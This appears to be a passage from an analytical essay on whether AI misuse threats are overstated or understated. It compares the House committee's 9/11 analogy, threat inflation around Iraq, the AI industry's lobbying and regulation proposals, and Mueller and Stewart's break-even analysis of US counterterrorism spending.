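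Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but their own results give little support for this. The leading American terms include privacy, employment, reliability and auditors, and none concerns weapons, attackers or survival. The term closest to a threat in the results table is a Chinese one, roughly "threateningness", that often occurs near *anquan*. By the Copenhagen School's standard, most of this is the language of ordinary regulation.

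The method also has weaknesses. The program kept certain "protected" terms, including "AI" and "safety", in the network even when they were only weakly associated statistically with other words, which may have made them look more central than they are. The researchers also had to decide in advance which Chinese phrases to treat as single terms. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so part of the American sample describes a policy that no longer exists.

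### The House committee and the "failure of imagination"

Terrorists hardly figured in the texts up to 2024, but they are central to the discussion of AI in the House Intelligence Committee's August 2026 review. The committee supported its warning with an analogy to September 11, quoting testimony from Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Buchanan said that in 2001 the government had failed to take seriously a threat that did not fit its categories, and that AI now presents a similar challenge because private companies hold the most important information and the technology is moving faster than institutions. The committee ended by urging the country not to lose "our capacity to imagine and prepare for the worst".

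The eleventh of the committee's twenty recommendations concerns AI and "Black Swan" risks, a popular term for rare, unexpected events with enormous consequences. The committee wrote that AI companies try to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but that such use is hard to control fully. It said no single approach would work and asked policymakers to consider carefully how to prevent such use. In the same recommendation, it urged the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave no estimate of how likely an attack is and asked for no new power to prevent one. The 2023 extinction statement was similarly vague about how to respond to a terrible danger.

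The other recommendations are mostly administrative.

| Subject | The committee's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cooperation between agencies and with others | Organise work around missions; connect information systems; reward shared results; train staff jointly; work more closely with local police and with companies; keep the National Counterterrorism Center in the lead |
| Catching foreign spies | Create a career path and a legal definition for counterintelligence; share information with the national centre for it; train members of Congress and their staff |
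| Expertise and methods | Make more use of public information; review classification; study past successes as well as failures; reconsider a reserve of former intelligence officers |
| Powers | Finish a biometric system that records foreigners entering and leaving; renew Section 702 surveillance for longer periods |
| Oversight | Coordinate the congressional committees that authorise and fund intelligence |
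| Technology | Address the "Black Swan" risks of AI; spend more on new technology |

Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers. Of the proposals, Section 702 and the biometric system have the most obvious consequences for privacy, and neither has much to do with AI misuse. Gizmodo estimated that only about a tenth of the review concerned AI.

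The committee suggested detecting foreign governments' covert campaigns with an approach that "lowers the bar on evidentiary proof" of their plans. There is a case for this, since such governments hide what they do. But if officials accept weaker evidence for one kind of threat, they will find more threats of that kind, real and imaginary, and the practice could easily spread to other kinds.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

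In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, published on the anniversary of the attacks, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that the committee has the history backwards. Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated talk of cyberattacks, worked as an intern in 1999 on a database of chemical and biological terrorism. By Lawson's account, officials then were imagining every conceivable new technological threat and did not know which to concentrate on. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were among the threats they favoured. Philip Bobbitt, a former National Security Council official, described the same two dangers in the *New York Times* the day before the anniversary, this time with AI added.

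The phrase "failure of imagination" goes back to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The commissioners blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and their evidence doesn't fully fit either reading.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios. They thought it unlikely because it would leave no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners, which they took to be al-Qaeda's aim. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an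 exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen jet full of explosives towards Washington.

The agencies failed to do anything systematic with the idea. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks, which the commissioners reduced to four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
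3. Collect intelligence on those signs, where that is feasible.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ways to get an earlier warning.

Nobody applied these steps to hijacked aircraft. The commissioners thought that if analysts had done so, they would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed someone able to fly a large jet, and that flight training was therefore a sign to watch for. In August 2001 senior CIA officials received a briefing about a suspicious student pilot, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it did not lead to any change.

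Analysts did apply these methods to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an exception the commissioners noted and Lawson's best support. Clarke also told the 9/11 Commission that one more warning about suicide hijackers would have been lost among tens of thousands of others, which is close to Lawson's point about not knowing where to look.

The claim that exotic threats crowded out the real one is harder to defend. The official who led analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 played down even the chemical and biological danger. Al-Qaeda received little attention of any kind. It had killed fewer than fifty Americans before September 2001, and the government had put far more effort into containing Serbia. When the CIA set up a branch of about ten analysts to think strategically about terrorism, insiders considered it a major bureaucratic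 victory, and the branch's chief started work on September 10, 2001. An agency this short of analysts could have missed the plot even if nobody had been worrying about anthrax. Lawson's claim that technological doom stories were one reason among several is plausible, but the stronger claim that imagination did not fail at all goes too far, since even Clarke's last warning was of hundreds of deaths, not thousands.

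A shortage of warnings was not the problem before September 11. The president's briefing of August 6, 2001, on Bin Laden's determination to strike in the United States, was the thirty-sixth that year to deal with him or al-Qaeda. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman told the House committee in May 2026 that treating September 11 as fundamentally an intelligence failure deserves scrutiny (Hoffman, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*).

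All this weakens the committee's analogy but does not make it useless. There are many warnings about AI and terrorism, which satisfies the first step. The committee said little about the other three. One telltale sign might be an attempt by someone with no laboratory connection to order DNA from a dangerous virus. Buchanan's remark about private companies is relevant to the third step because those companies would see much of the evidence before any government did.

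### Who has accepted the claim?

The 9/11 Commission found no major national survey by an American polling organisation that asked about terrorism in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Pollsters often ask about AI, but seldom in a way that shows whether people accept it as a threat to survival. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Their concerns could be about jobs, cheating at school or fake pictures. The survey shows that a politician who warns about AI will find a willing audience, but not whether that audience would accept emergency powers.

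Votes in Congress are similarly ambiguous. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators had heard about child safety, artists' voices and states' rights as well as catastrophe, so the vote shows that they wanted to keep ordinary regulation available. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its review by voice vote. A voice vote leaves no record of individual positions, and the approval commits nobody to a new law.

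By September 16, 2026, more than a hundred House Democrats had called for the chamber to cancel its recess and deal with what they called an "AI crisis". Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that day that the House would probably leave anyway until after the November elections, according to a reporter's post quoted in Stewartson (2026), *Snap Out of It*, a newsletter article hostile to the idea of a crisis. Roughly a quarter of the House was thus willing to use the language of emergency, but the leaders who control its calendar were not. The supporters belonged to the minority party and an election was a few weeks away, so some of them may have taken up the issue for reasons other than alarm about AI.

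AI companies have been trying to persuade the same people. According to an *Axios* report of October 9, they are rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on banks, power or water that they expect within six to twelve months, and are hurrying to educate members of Congress. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) cites these details and objects that news coverage treats such scenarios as evidence. If a company rehearses for a blackout, that shows its staff are worried, but readers still need to know what they have seen that worries them.

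Intelligence agencies usually write more cautiously. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. AI has become much better at hacking since then, and the forecast may prove wrong. But anyone can check it because it specifies a capability and a date, unlike a statement that terrorists "could" use AI.

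Published estimates force people who disagree to do so openly. Before September 2001, some American officials saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every year or two, while others saw it as the leading edge of a much larger movement. Intelligence agencies produced no national estimate on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks, and the two sides never had to debate the question. A formal estimate of AI misuse would at least make officials say how likely they think each kind of attack is. They could still be wrong, even with cautious wording. The FAA's analysts were cautious in 1999, but they were wrong because they misunderstood what the hijackers wanted.

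## Why are some threats overstated and others understated?

The US government underestimated the threat from al-Qaeda before September 2001 and overestimated the threat from Iraq less than two years later, with many of the same officials in charge. A good explanation has to cover both mistakes. Scholars have written mostly about exaggeration, partly because the Iraq War was a clear case of it.

### Four explanations of threat inflation

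Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into realism, psychology, domestic politics and constructivism.

Realists' explanation starts with uncertainty, since governments cannot see inside one another's laboratories. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who contributed to Thrall and Cramer's book, thinks the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was an honest mistake. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, had tried for decades to build a nuclear bomb, and had obstructed inspectors. According to Kreps's 2011 review, Jervis argues that almost everyone read the scattered evidence the same way.

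Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that the systematic errors people make in interpreting such evidence mostly favour hawks, the people readiest to use force. For example, people tend to blame a rival's hostile act on the rival's character and overlook its circumstances. They also tend to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, which researchers call probability neglect.

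Other scholars stress domestic politics, where exaggeration can win votes for a politician or money for an agency. In *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin Friedman argues that American government spreads power so widely that a sense of danger is one of the few things that gets everyone to act. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long bipartisan tradition of persuading through fear, with climate change and China as examples.

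Constructivists ask how a society comes to see something as a threat. Britain has more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but Americans worry more about North Korea's because they regard Britain as a friend. Securitization theory belongs to this school.

These scholars disagree about whether leaders inflate threats deliberately. Friedman believes that leaders mislead the public on purpose and that this is the main reason nations misjudge danger. He suspects that scholars prefer to blame misperception because it makes their own advice seem more valuable. The American Prospect (2012) published the opposite view, that bad faith happens but nobody should assume it is the main cause. Friedman does accept that people can inflate a threat without lying. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches, with stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, may say nothing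 false but leaves out how likely an avalanche is on that slope.

Jane Cramer compared three of the four explanations in her 2002 dissertation, *National security panics*, using exaggerated American fears of the Soviet Union in 1950, 1960 and 1980. Domestic politics explained all three cases best. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was actually ahead. Uncertainty contributed significantly in 1950 but was not the source of the error. Because all her cases were exaggerations, they cannot show why governments ignore other threats. Kreps similarly warns that scholars who generalise from Iraq may expect threat inflation too often.

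### Why public debate did not correct the claims about Iraq

In a democracy, bad arguments for war are supposed to lose because opponents, journalists and experts can test them in public. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examines why it failed in the 2002 and 2003 debate over invading Iraq.

He distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough:

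- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker accepts weak evidence for the worst case and demands strong evidence against it.
- The reasoning is circular, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons.

His most useful example is the claim, made by officials in September 2002, that Iraq was trying to import aluminium tubes suited only to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Experts at the Energy and State Departments had already concluded that the evidence did not support this. The tubes had a coating that suited rockets but would not have worked in centrifuges, and Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment.

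In October, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration released part of a secret intelligence estimate but held back forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department intelligence bureau's conclusion that the tubes were not for nuclear use. Anyone who relied on the published version would have thought the agencies agreed. The public did not see the dissents until July 2003, after the invasion.

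Secrecy is only part of the explanation. UN nuclear inspectors worked in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003 and reported openly that they had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. Kaufmann himself thinks that people outside the government had enough information to rebut nearly all the claims. But in a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52% to 36% that they would trust the administration over the inspectors.

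For years the debate had been about whether Iraq would attack its neighbours, and most experts thought American power could prevent that. The administration also shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans, and politicians who doubted it risked looking soft. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned what the administration said about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

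Cramer disputes part of this account. In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), she argues that neither the president's powers nor public fear explains the failure, because the opposition, which then held a majority, had already fallen silent in early 2002. According to Kreps, she attributes this to a norm of patriotism that made Democrats want to appear strong. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz object that Kaufmann exaggerates the president's advantages and neglects the independent role of the media. Krebs and Kaufmann also debated the matter in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Whoever is right, contrary evidence was not enough without someone in authority who was willing to use it.

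AI companies also control private information, including test results and records of how customers use their models. A company can publish a frightening test and withhold a reassuring one, or the reverse. Unlike the White House, an AI company has rivals of similar standing that can contradict it, but this helps only when their interests differ. If a weakness affects every company's models, they may all prefer to keep quiet.

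### What an official risks by acting or waiting

Threat inflation can happen without anyone lying. Suppose an official hears of a possible attack that would do $2 billion of damage, and a $100 million precaution would certainly prevent it. In arbitrary points, the official personally loses 1 for ordering the precaution, because of the quarrel over the budget, and 200 for missing an attack, because of the hearings, the headlines and perhaps a lost job.

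| | An attack is coming | No attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Order the precaution** | Public loses $100 million; official loses 1 point | Public loses $100 million; official loses 1 point |
| **Do nothing** | Public loses $2 billion; official loses 200 points | Nobody loses anything |

A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is greater than the loss from acting divided by the loss from failing to act before an attack. For the public, that threshold is $100 million ÷ $2 billion, or 5%. For the official, it is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. When the probability is between 0.5% and 5%, the official gains from a precaution that costs the public more than it saves.

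If the chance of an attack is 2%, the precaution prevents an average of $40 million of damage but costs $100 million. It also cuts the official's average loss from 4 points to 1, so an honest official would probably order it and call it prudent. Experience won't correct the habit, because with the precaution in place, a prevented attack looks the same from outside as no attempted attack. A quiet year therefore seems to prove that the precaution worked.

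Honest people can also produce inflated warnings. Suppose five analysts estimate the chance of an attack at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%. The average is 2.5%, which is too low to justify a proposed precaution. But only the analyst who estimated 6% sees a reason to brief the minister, so the minister hears only the highest estimate.

The aftermath of the Iraq invasion suggests that the penalty for overstating a threat is small. Kaufmann reports that a year later 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Half said they would be less likely to believe such claims from President Bush again, but 45% said they would be just as likely to, and voters re-elected him that November. The penalty for missing an attack may also be smaller than the table suggests, since George Tenet, the CIA director on September 11, kept his job until 2004. But officials act on the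 blame they expect, which may be much greater than the blame they would get.

### Why some threats get too little attention

Officials expect blame mainly for failing to stop the kind of attack that people already fear. If almost nobody expected an attack, its victims can hardly single out one official for missing it, so the 200-point figure in the table would be smaller. This fits the case of al-Qaeda before 2001, when even specialists thought a suicide hijacking was unlikely.

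Friedman expects the response to a threat to depend on how that response distributes costs and benefits, because people organise when they have a lot to gain or lose and seldom do when the stakes for each of them are small.

| | Costs spread over many people | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Expensive, aggressive response | Open fight and a more balanced response |
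| **Benefits spread over many people** | Indifference | Little response |

On this account, AI misuse could easily attract too much spending in one place and too little in another. A large contract for AI-based defences belongs at the top left of the table, because taxpayers would share the cost while a few contractors collected the money. A rule that every seller of made-to-order DNA must screen its customers belongs at the bottom right, because it would put the cost on a small industry and protect everyone a little. The table does not take into account how serious the danger is.

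Friedman also expects reactions to lag behind changes in the danger, because the agencies and companies that grew up around an old threat remain when it fades. In the Cato Institute's *A Dangerous World*, Francis Gavin observes that alarm about nuclear weapons has persisted even though the danger of nuclear catastrophe has fallen enormously. Friedman's argument applies to think tanks as well, since Cato has long argued for a smaller military role abroad and so has its own reasons to find threats exaggerated.

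### Who gains from alarm about AI?

A company that warns that its model could help someone build a weapon is also advertising the model's power. The warning may lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. "Regulatory capture" is the usual term for an industry coming to control the rules meant to restrain it.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has faced this charge through the autumn of 2026. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf welcomed the argument about commercial pressure but asked why anyone would let the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong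 Way*, also wanted regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI did not design.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather let people sue over harmful products than have the government approve models in advance. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own interest in light regulation.

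Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which partly answers the challenge that Anthropic should go first. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Giving up six weeks in a close race suggests that Amodei is sincere, but outsiders can learn little from it about how large the danger is.

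The most revealing dispute concerned a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main provisions. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would count. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

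Safety advocates thought Anthropic's AI bill was far too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that the bill read like a victory for business interests and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators, who would not need a licence, to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price.

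Sacks thought the bill reached too far. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does cover more companies over time. A start-up that now trains at a sixteenth of the threshold and doubles its computing every year would reach it in four years.

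Critics cited the same document to accuse Anthropic of seeking both too little regulation and too much. Both criticisms could be partly right, since a bill can ask little of the largest companies and still burden small ones with paperwork. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Who gains from calm?

Playing down misuse lets a company release models sooner and face fewer rules. But the usual argument for fewer rules is less direct and relies on alarm about a different danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of companies and politicians citing competition with China as a reason to regulate less. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal rules that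 would override state laws on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Someone who argues this way can accept that misuse is dangerous, as long as officials believe that falling behind is worse. Abiri replies that a lead gained through deregulation would not last, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

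Reassurance can also go beyond the evidence. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, treated earlier warnings as a lesson in premature regulation. It cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that the "current generation" of language models did not raise the risk of a biological attack, and an OpenAI study that found at most mild uplift from GPT-4. Those findings were reasonable for the models of the time, but the foundation drew a conclusion about language models in general, which several developers were no longer willing to rely on by 2025.

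### What a motive says about the truth of a claim

Knowing that a speaker stands to gain from a claim should make a listener trust the claim less, but it does not make the opposite more likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would certainly like the publicity, so it would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should believe that the model is dangerous with probability

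(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%.

If the same warning came from a tester who raises false alarms only 10% of the time, the answer would be 50%. The developer's warning is much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. The same calculation applies when a company says its model is safe.

People without a commercial interest can also overstate threats. Abiri, a law professor, writes that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" in the medium term, but gives no probability. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Most of that literature concerns loss of control, so the finding may not apply to misuse. But their advice that readers focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions it would require does apply.

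### A checklist for warnings and reassurances

The questions below apply equally to someone who says there is nothing to worry about. A true warning can fail some of them, especially if the danger is new. An analyst who warned of suicide hijackings in 1999 could have described the plot in detail but could not have given a reliable probability.

1. Does the speaker say how likely the harm is? "Could" covers everything from an even chance to one in a billion. A wide range is an acceptable answer.
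2. Does the speaker describe the attack path? A biological attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and experts can check whether AI helps with each step. If it helps with only the easiest one, the danger has barely changed.
3. Does the speaker compare AI with the tools people already have? Without that comparison nobody can estimate uplift.
4. Does the speaker make a prediction that could turn out wrong? In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI would pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years. That period has ended, so people can compare his forecast with what models can now do.
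5. Does the speaker change position when the evidence changes? The CIA told the White House in early 2002 that a story about Iraq buying uranium from Niger was not credible. President Bush repeated it in January 2003.
6. Can someone independent see the data? This question matters most, because the answers to the others may depend on it. Before the Iraq vote, the public could read the estimate but not the forty caveats and dissents. With AI, the equivalent is a company that publishes a summary of its safety tests and keeps the full results, or that chooses and pays the only outsiders who see them.

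## How much did the United States overspend on counterterrorism, and how is that known?

After September 11, 2001, American officials often warned of another attack but seldom estimated how likely one was. The government created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to prevent such attacks. Two researchers searched the department's reports for the likelihood of an attack and found only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent".

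John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, concluded that the United States had spent far too much on counterterrorism. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) uses a break-even analysis, which calculates how many attacks the new spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Readers can judge whether that number is believable without trusting anyone's forecast.

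### What the country spent

Federal spending on homeland security roughly tripled between 2001 and 2009, after adjusting for inflation. Mueller and Stewart also counted the growth in intelligence, state and local, and private spending, as well as costs that appear in no budget, such as time lost in airport queues. The figures below are increases over the 2001 level, in billions of 2010 dollars.

| | 2009 alone | 2001 to 2011 |
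|---|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | 50 | 360 |
| Federal intelligence | 15 | 110 |
| State and local governments | 10 | 110 |
| Private companies | 10 | 110 |
| **Direct spending** | **85** | **690** |
| Terrorism insurance premiums | 4 | 40 |
| Delays from airport screening | 10 | 100 |
| Extra road deaths | 3 | 32 |
| Lost output and consumer welfare | 30 | 245 |
| **Opportunity costs** | **47** | **417** |

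The total cost of counterterrorism is about $1.1 trillion, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It includes road deaths because airport delays lead some people to drive short distances instead of flying, and driving is more dangerous. One study estimated 500 or more extra deaths a year.

The opportunity costs are less certain than the direct spending. The largest item is an estimate of what the economy lost through security rules, not a recorded expense. Insurers also return some premiums to customers as claims, so counting all premiums as a cost overstates it. But Mueller and Stewart left these items out of their main calculation, so its result does not depend on them. They documented the accounting at greater length in their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011).

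Later totals differ mainly because they count different things. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, counted $548 billion in spending to prevent terrorism at home between 2001 and 2016, according to The Intercept's *Latest Estimate Pegs Cost of Wars at Nearly $5 Trillion* (2016). The Costs of War Project's *U.S. Federal Budget*, a research page at Brown University, gives more than $1.1 trillion by 2025. The project describes that figure both as counterterrorism spending at home and as everything the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has spent. It is safer to read it as the DHS total, which includes disaster relief and the Coast Guard.

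Adding the wars gives a much larger total. In September 2026, the project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) repeated its estimate of $8 trillion, including about $2.3 trillion for military operations and $2.2 trillion for veterans' care, most of which the government has yet to pay.

### The break-even calculation

Mueller and Stewart calculated the benefit of a security measure with a short formula:

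benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss in the attack × share of the risk removed

A measure breaks even when the benefit equals the cost. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attacks needed:

attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

The cost estimate of $75 billion a year includes only the increase in government spending, of which $50 billion was for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for states and cities.

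They assumed that the security measures in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45%. They considered this generous to the government, since people usually adopt the cheapest and most effective precautions first. For example, a study of shopping centres found that reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which costs far more, cut it by only 15%.

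They took $100 million as a high estimate of the loss from a small successful attack, like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The result is

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year.

In their abstract, Mueller and Stewart wrote that the new measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. That slightly misdescribes their formula, in which 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed each year if the country had no security measures. The new spending would prevent 45% of them, or 750, which at $100 million each come to $75 billion. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), their paper for the Cato Institute, where Mueller is a senior fellow, correctly gives the figure as about two prevented attacks a day.

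| Size of attack | Loss | Attacks needed with no security at all | Attacks the new spending would then prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Larger bombing | $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 13 years |
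| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

The 45% is a guess, but even if the new measures had removed all of the risk, they would have needed to prevent 750 small bombings a year to justify their cost. Mueller and Stewart (2014) repeated the exercise in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, raising the share to 50% and the loss from a Times Square bomb to $500 million. The country would still have had to face 300 such attacks a year, almost one a day, for the spending to be justified.

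### Lives saved and acceptable risk

Mueller and Stewart also compared terrorism with other dangers by cost per life saved, which American regulators routinely estimate for safety rules. A study for DHS recommended valuing a saved life at about $7 million, and perhaps twice that for deaths that people especially dread. The country spent about $100 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, including what it had already been spending before 2001. At $14 million per life, that spending would have to save about 7,000 lives a year to be justified (Mueller and Stewart say 6,000 to 7,000). *Counterterrorism Spending*, a later blog post from Downsizing the Government, used the same method with a value of $15 million, the highest available estimate. That lowers the answer only to about 6,700.

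Islamist extremists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after September 11. By comparison, the Los Angeles police would justify their $1.3 billion budget by saving about 185 lives a year, in a city with about 300 murders and a similar number of road deaths. Most people would find it believable that the police save that many, and the police also direct traffic and arrest burglars.

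The other test is whether a danger is large enough to need more regulation. Between 1970 and 2012, including the September 11 attacks, an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 4 million a year.

| Danger in the United States | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Road accidents, 2008 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Terrorism, 2001 alone | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub, 2003 | 1 in 950,000 |
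| Terrorism, average for 1970 to 2012 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lightning, average for 1999 to 2008 | 1 in 7 million |

Regulators in several rich countries generally consider a risk unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000. A review of 132 American decisions on cancer-causing pollution found that regulators never acted on a risk below 1 in 700,000. Terrorism deaths would have to rise fortyfold to reach 1 in 100,000. When passengers worried that X-ray body scanners might cause cancer, the head of airport security unintentionally applied this standard by calling the exposure very small and within safety limits. Mueller and Stewart calculated that the cancer risk from one scan was higher than the chance of terrorists killing a passenger on one flight.

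These comparisons measure only the danger that remained after the government spent the money, and a defender of the spending would say it is the reason the danger was small.

### What the absence of attacks proves

No attack on the scale of September 11 has struck the United States since 2001, either because the spending worked or because few people were trying. To find out which, Mueller and Stewart looked for evidence that serious plots would have left behind.

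They found 54 cases between 2001 and 2013 in which Islamist extremists had planned or carried out violence in the United States. Some plotters dreamed of bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge, but few seemed capable of an attack that would cause $500 million in losses. Officials sometimes claim to have stopped other plots that they can't reveal. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Prosecutors had also convicted some suspected terrorists of minor offences, such as immigration violations. None of those who later went free in the United States appeared among the 54 cases.

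The timing of plots also casts doubt on the spending, because there were few in the months just after September 11, before most of the new measures existed. Passengers and crew stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor reported the car bomb in Times Square. Michael Sheehan, who once ran counterterrorism for the New York police, wrote that "the big wins had little to do with the new programs".

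The same assumptions can also be applied to the attacks that succeeded. The two costliest in those twelve years were the shooting at Fort Hood in 2009, at about $100 million, and the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, at about $500 million. Together they cost an average of $50 million a year. If security measures removed 95% of the risk, that $50 million was the remaining 5%, and losses without any measures would have been about $1 billion a year. The new spending would have prevented 45% of that, or $450 million a year, at a cost of $75 billion a year. To break even, old and new measures together would have had to stop about 99.97% of the damage. Including the 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub, which killed 49 people, would raise the losses, but by far less than the factor of 167 needed to break even.

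This is strong evidence about ordinary terrorism, but twelve years are too few to show much about an attack that might come once in fifty years. In September 2014 Mueller and Stewart wrote that the West had seen no major terrorist attack since 2005 and that terrorism seemed to be declining. Fourteen months later, Islamic State gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris. The attack showed that the trend could reverse quickly, though it did not refute their arithmetic, since those deaths, valued at $7 million each, represent a loss of about $0.9 billion.

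Hoffman told the House Intelligence Committee that the absence of another catastrophe did not make American security infallible. He believes the threat has grown while budget cuts and staff losses have weakened the agencies, citing the FBI's decision to shorten training for new agents from twenty-one weeks to sixteen. He adds that right-wing extremists now commit most terrorist killings in the United States. The 54 cases exclude them, although Mueller and Stewart doubted that including other terrorists would change their conclusions. If the agencies are as weak as Hoffman says, the next few years will test what the spending achieved, but only roughly, because the threat is changing too.

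### Rare disasters, war and fear

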